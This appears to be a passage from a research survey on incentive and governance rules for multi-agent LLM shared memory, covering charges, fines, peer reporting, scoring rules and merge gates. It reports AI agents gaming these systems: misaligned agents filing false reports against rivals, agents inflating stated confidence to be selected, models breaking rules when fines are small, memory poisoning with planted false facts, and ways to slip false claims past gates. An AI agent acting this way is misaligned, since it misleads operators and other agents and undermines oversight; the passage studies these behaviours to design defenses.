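In the slanting game with five agents and $d = 2$, agents with private payoffs should slant when $b$ is above 2, and agents with a common payoff only when $b$ is above 10. The two groups should therefore behave alike at $b = 1$ and $b = 12$ but differently at $b = 3$ or $b = 7$. A difference at $b = 1$ would suggest that the agents were reacting to the wording of the prompt. Telling agents about payoffs tests only how they respond to a description. To learn what happens when owners keep whichever agents earn most, researchers would also have to train or select agents on each payoff.

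Yadav and colleagues' bonus test partly follows this design, because it changed payoffs but kept the tasks and models the same. But the bonus rewarded individual acts of sharing, the agents sent information directly to each other, and no agent gained by misleading readers. Malenfant varied an agent's share of a team reward, but the agent chose whether to gather information for a partner, not whether to slant an entry. WildRegistry included sites that gained from attracting readers, but it compared sites that rewrote their profiles with sites that could not. In a further run, the same ten sites could rewrite their profiles to improve selection quality instead of their own exposure, which would separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of rewriting.

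## Writing rules and payments that change the equilibrium

In the slanting game, a slanted entry causes the five agents a total loss of 10 units, but its author bears only 2 of them. An operator can change what the author gains or loses from the entry. It can also change the merge or read rule so that the entry reaches or persuades fewer readers. Researchers have tested some of these rules with agents that could respond to them, and others only on errors they planted in advance. Tests on planted errors measure how well a rule handles those errors, but not what agents would write once the rule was in force.

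### Charging for the harm

Suppose the operator charges $\tau$ for each slanted entry, so that slanting brings its author $b - d - \tau$. The entry costs each of the other $n-1$ agents $d$. The author's decision therefore matches the group's interest when

$$\tau = (n-1)d.$$

With $n = 5$ and $d = 2$, the charge is 8. An agent then slants only if $b$ is above 10, which is when slanting raises total welfare. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines as a per-unit charge equal to the cost each unit imposes on others. With 20 outside readers, the charge rises to 48.

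At $b = 3$, any charge above 1 would stop the slanting. If the operator charges 8, it doesn't need to know $b$, which varies between firms and which they may conceal. A charge of 0.9 would change nothing, because the author would still gain 0.1 by slanting. Inexact charges work better when agents choose a quantity. In the earlier clutter example, where the right charge was 2 per entry, a charge of 1 would cut each agent's output from 4 entries to 3 and recover 7.5 of the 10 units lost.

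The effect of the charge also depends on who receives the money. If the operator returned each charge in equal shares to all five agents, the author would get back 1.6 of its 8 and would slant whenever $b$ was above 8.4. If the operator instead split the 8 equally among the other four agents, the author would bear the full charge and each of the others would recover exactly the 2 it lost, but they would also have a reason to accuse an accurate author.

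The same reasoning leads to a subsidy for entries that help others. In the bug-fix game with a writing cost of 4, a payment of 3 for the first copy, equal to what that copy saves the other agent, would raise its author's payoff from −1 to 2. Liang and colleagues' sequential public-goods mechanism uses similar rewards.

Charges can also drive agents away. Suppose only one firm can slant, and it gains 9 by doing so. Without a charge, it gets 7 and the other four firms lose 2 each. With the charge, it writes accurately and gets 0. The others are 8 better off in total, so they could pay the firm 7 to stay and still gain 1. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which payments that sum to zero can improve an equilibrium without making anyone worse off. In a registry,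 though, paying for restraint would reward any firm that could plausibly threaten to slant.

If agents can choose between stores, they may avoid the one that charges. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. Reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it.

### Fines when detection is uncertain

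If the operator catches a slanted entry with probability $\rho$ and fines its author $F$, the author expects to lose $\rho F$. The smallest fine that deters slanting is therefore

$$F = \frac{b-d}{\rho}.$$

With $b = 3$, $d = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is 10. If the operator also wrongly fines 5% of accurate entries, deterrence depends only on the difference between the two rates, $0.1 - 0.05$, so the fine must rise to 20. An accurate author then loses 1 per entry on average and may stop writing.

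Fines for software agents need not be monetary. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists lower training rewards, lower trust scores and restricted access as alternatives. Excluding an agent works as a fine only if its owner values continued access enough and can't return under a new account.

The formula assumes that agents weigh expected losses, but some do so only after the operator mentions a fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend a supplier when the law required a certified one. The cheapest certified supplier charged \$2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the requirement but mentioned no fine. It complied 34% of the time with a \$2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit, and always with a \$7,200 fine and a "likely" audit.

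The formula predicts the recovery but not the full compliance without a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance under a small fine to a study of daycare centres, where fining parents for late pickups made late pickups more common because parents treated the fine as a price. Five of the twelve models complied every time despite the small fine, and each figure comes from at most 25 trials. Still, a fine that is too small may be worse than a rule with no fine. Publicising penalties may help. Under a more weakly worded rule, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined.

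Other agents ignore penalties. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. In a public goods game reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish each other raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of small language models, which often punished the most generous players. Fines could still work, but more slowly, because an agent's owner can replace it if it keeps incurring them.

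### Letting agents report each other

An operator that can't check every entry might ask agents to report violations, which raises $\rho$ but also gives them another action to use strategically. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

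The simplest rule removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. The rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

A better rule gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. Reports from agents with a low reputation count for less, and a small language model checks the accused agent only when the reports against it carry enough weight. After $v$ valid and $f$ false reports, an agent's reputation is

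$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

Each false report damages an agent's reputation more than the one before, so the agent can't hide false reports among valid ones. With $k = 3$, ten valid and ten false reports leave it with a reputation of 0.07. If valid and false reports counted equally, its reputation would be 0.52.

The table shows how well each rule singled out violators when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

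| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove authors of false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating losses | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Among the chatbots, removing agents that made false reports did worse than chance because it punished honest mistakes as severely as abuse. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, which included agents prompted to win by any means. The agents saw their rewards each round and could change their behaviour, so the experiment does test incentives, but it lasted only 15 rounds and the agents did not share a memory.

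### When nobody can measure quality

An operator that can't tell slanted entries from accurate ones could charge for every entry. This would reduce clutter but also discourage useful entries, and an agent would still gain 1 unit more from slanting an entry than from writing it accurately. Wikipedia's neutrality rules have a similar effect in the editing model, where they add effort to every sentence.

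Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards honest reports without checking them against the truth. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and two agents each run a test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time. In a simple version, each receives $P$ if their reports match. If one agent's test comes out bad, the probability that the other's does too is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the other agent is honest, reporting "bad" then earns $0.68P$ on average and reporting "good" earns $0.32P$. An agent that would otherwise gain 1 by writing "good" should therefore be honest if $P$ is at least $1/0.36$, or about 2.8.

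But if both agents always write "good", their reports always match and they get the full payment. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that such uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as honesty, and that the method fails if the agents' private information is unrelated. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough pool, even when agents start with different beliefs. The agents may still settle on a different equilibrium, especially if one firm owns several of them.

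### Paying agents to state their true confidence

Sometimes an operator must decide which entries to show readers before it can check them. If it asks each agent how likely its entry is to be useful and shows the entry with the highest estimate, agents have a reason to exaggerate.

A pivot payment makes each agent pay for its effect on the others. Suppose agents A, B and C report probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for a single slot. A gets the slot and pays 0.6, B's report, because B would have gotten the slot without A. A also receives a credit of 1 if its entry proves useful, so its expected credit is 0.8. If B exaggerated to 0.9 and won, it would pay 0.8 for an expected credit of 0.6.

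Pivot payments leave agents free to misstate their confidence when this doesn't change who wins. A could report 0.95, for example, and get the same payoff. A proper scoring rule removes this freedom, because an agent maximises its expected payment only by reporting its true belief. One such rule, the Brier score, pays

$$1-(r-y)^2,$$

where $r$ is the report and $y$ is 1 if the entry proves useful and 0 if not. An agent that believes the probability is $q$ loses $(r-q)^2$ on average by reporting $r$.

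The Brier score alone doesn't ensure honest reports when those reports decide which entries readers see. An agent whose true estimate is just below the cutoff can win a place by exaggerating slightly, and its expected score drops very little. If a place is worth 0.1 on the Brier scale, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever its true estimate is less than about 0.32 below the cutoff.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines pivot payments and the Brier score in a method called audited pivot scoring. The operator also subtracts whatever the agent gains from being selected. It audits a random sample of entries, including some it did not select, and scales up the payments on those entries so that the average is the same as if every entry were audited. Under the model's assumptions, honesty is each agent's unique best response, whatever the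 others report.

In the main experiment, six agents competed for two places on each of 200 web searches. When selection earned a reward and nothing discouraged exaggeration, their stated confidence rose by 0.218. The next table shows how often agents that should have missed the cutoff passed it by misreporting. In some runs, the agents had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report.

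| Payment rule | Crossed the cutoff, no calculator | Crossed the cutoff, with calculator | Same selection as honest reports, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | 95.8% | – | – |
| Benefit plus Brier score | 51.6% | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score, benefit subtracted | – | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | – | 0.8% | 85.5% |

With the Brier score alone, agents crossed the cutoff more often when they had the calculator, presumably because they could see that exaggerating raised their payment. Subtracting the benefit of selection produced most of the improvement. The pivot payment helped mainly when payoff estimates were noisy, cutting selection errors from 18.6% to 11.2%. The experiment doesn't test whether agents would report honestly under the full mechanism without a calculator. Auditing only 10% of entries made payments far more variable, and the operator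 audited nothing on more than half of the searches.

The mechanism allocates attention between agents on a task and does not govern memory. Each agent fixes its answer before stating its confidence, so the mechanism does not stop it from slanting the answer. The operator must also know how much each agent gains from being selected, but a registry rarely knows how much a seller profits from an extra sale. With a 5% error in the value of being selected, the mechanism matched the honest selection only 46.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion and the operator's budget to future work.

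### Abstaining instead of overwriting

Merge rules can reduce the reward for a false entry without payments. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* replaces last-write-wins with a fixed formula that averages a claim's recency, the strength of its evidence and its author's track record in the subject. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps the old claim active and stores the new one as a pending alternative. The formula ignores agents' stated confidence, so they gain nothing by exaggerating it.

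Suppose the store holds a day-old claim backed by a database record, and another agent contradicts it without evidence. If both agents have a neutral track record of 0.5, then under the default settings the old claim scores $(0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63$ and the new one scores $(1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60$, so the system keeps both.

The paper compares the two rules on conflicting answers to real questions and on a synthetic benchmark:

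| | Questions, last write wins | Questions, score | Synthetic, last write wins | Synthetic, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 89.5% | 20.6% | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Wrong overwrites, among decided cases | 12.2% | 3.9% | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Correct decisions, among all cases | 34.3% | 8.7% | 56.8% | 39.9% |

The new rule results in fewer wrong overwrites, but it resolves far fewer cases, and the total number of correct decisions is lower. The last row counts every abstention as an error, which is too harsh if readers can examine both claims and choose between them.

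### Repeated claims from one source

Agreement between agents is good evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each source is right 70% of the time. Three independent sources that support the claim raise its probability to 93%. If all three copied the same note, the probability is only 70%.

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, test a rule for deciding which claims enter long-term memory. The rule groups observations that share a source, prompt or tool, checks for counterevidence, and then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review. On synthetic data, 59.7% of the claims promoted by a rule that only counted repetitions should not have been promoted. The new rule reduced this to 4.0% and sent 15% of claims to review.

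The results on real traces were less encouraging. Among 120 claims from the researchers' own projects, the rule sent 69% to review and directly promoted only 45% of the good ones. Reviewing every claim that lacked independent support was almost exactly as safe and required fewer reviews. The researchers also selected 133 high-impact claims from outside coding agents, and human reviewers found none of them safe to promote automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic verification check, often because the check counted routine test output as proof.

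### Showing contradictions, and why gates disagree

A store can show readers conflicting claims together instead of choosing between them. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested this change to the read rule with three debating agents and a judge, all running on gpt-oss-120b. The agents answered questions from a memory of long conversations, in which the researchers had planted 122 false facts, each contradicting a true fact and carrying a later date. Agents saw either the top-ranked claim or all the conflicting claims with their sources.

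Showing the contradictions raised F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 1) from 0.116 to 0.456. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7, and the prompts were only slightly longer. The F1 gain was much smaller in earlier runs because the search often failed to retrieve the contradiction. Giving the agents the entire conversation was still more accurate than any form of retrieval, but it used about 13 times as many tokens.

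The researchers also tested a write gate, which decides whether to admit each new fact. Adding the gate lowered F1 by 0.075 when agents could already see contradictions. Meng and colleagues' *EQUIMEM* also filters writes, but it raised scores in every combination they tested.

The gate that failed scores a fact higher if the store already contains the people or things it mentions. Every planted falsehood passed that test, but only 53% of the correct answers did, so falsehoods scored higher than true facts about something new. *EQUIMEM* instead measures how much an entry would change other agents' searches, which means comparing the entry with what it would displace. The failed gate also marked existing facts as out of date 123 times, sometimes when they were true, and rejected only 3 falsehoods. The baselines differ too. Meng and colleagues started from an unprotected memory, whereas here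 the agents could already weigh both claims, so a filter could help less and was more likely to do harm.

A gate can also do harm if it runs its checks in the wrong order. MemClaw, the commercial service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, filters out near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions. Two sentences that place a service in different regions are almost identical as text, so the filter can reject a contradiction as a duplicate. In a test of 400 writes, the filter rejected 206, some of them true duplicates. In all 90 cases where both conflicting writes got through, MemClaw correctly marked the older one as outdated.

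Gates affect incentives as well as accuracy. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting any update that contradicts established core facts. This favours the agent whose claim is established first, whereas a last-write-wins rule favours the agent that writes last. Showing both claims makes timing much less important. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, false facts succeeded in 18% of cases when agents saw one claim and 6% when they saw both. If the same rates held in a registry, the gain from slanting would fall by about two-thirds, and so would the smallest fine that would deter it.

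### Scope, provenance and version history

A governed memory system controls who can read an entry (scope), records where it came from (provenance) and keeps its earlier versions. Each of these controls can change a number in the slanting game. If only two agents can read an entry, the harm to agents other than its author falls from 8 to 2, although the author's gain may fall too. Provenance records raise $\rho$ if someone checks them and the penalty reaches the owner. A version history lets an operator restore an earlier version of an entry, which shortens the time a slanted one can benefit its author.

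In tests on the live service, MemClaw traced all 50 chains of four linked entries to the right writers. At first, an agent could fetch another group's entry by its identifier without permission, but after a fix none of 36 such attempts succeeded. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that several people share, found no method that was at once useful, able to keep information from unauthorised people, and reliable at forgetting what users asked it to delete.

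The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* applies several of her principles to agent memory:

- **Boundaries.** Each agent has private memory, separate from what everyone shares.
- **Monitoring.** The store records the source and earlier versions of each entry.
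- **Graduated requirements.** Shared entries need evidence and approval, while private notes face lighter rules.
- **Conflict resolution.** A person or a formal process has the final decision.

A correction supersedes the old entry without erasing it, so agents can learn from the mistake. Ostrom's own principles also include sanctions that grow with repeated violations. Ye and Steinhardt's escalating rule is closer to these sanctions than graduated approval is.

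The paper's evidence comes from one running system with 12 recorded events. Before the system had a review process, a memory file kept three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. A fabrication still occurred after the process was added, and it led to a new rule about when to abstain. There was no comparison group, so these records can't show that the principles changed what agents had reason to write. The paper also warns that if an automatic metric decides which entries survive, agents may optimize for the metric instead of its purpose, while human review is slow and depends on the reviewer's judgement.

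### How writers might respond

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could adapt to the reporting rules, Zhou and colleagues' agents could adapt to the payments, and the websites in the tests of Delivery-Evidence Credit could change their profiles. None of these experiments established that the agents had reached a Nash equilibrium, but they did let agents look for ways around the rules. The rules in the next table have not been tested this way.

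| Rule | What the tests held fixed | A response they did not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict score with abstention | The set of claims | Posting a weak claim again once its rival is older |
| Grouping claims by source | The recorded traces | Repeating a claim through tools and prompts that look unrelated |
| Showing contradictions | The planted falsehoods | Contradicting every true entry that helps a competitor |
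| Filtering near-duplicates | A script of writes | Posting a false claim first, so that the filter rejects the correction |

The response in the first row would work in the earlier example. With a 24-hour half-life for recency, the database claim's score falls to 0.55 after two days. An unsupported contradiction posted then would still score 0.60 and would replace the claim.

Researchers could test such rules by training a single agent to maximise its private payoff while keeping the rule and the other agents' strategies fixed. If the agent learned to gain by slanting what it writes, accurate writing would not be an equilibrium under that rule. If it failed, a better-trained agent might still succeed, so the test can't prove that accurate writing is an equilibrium.
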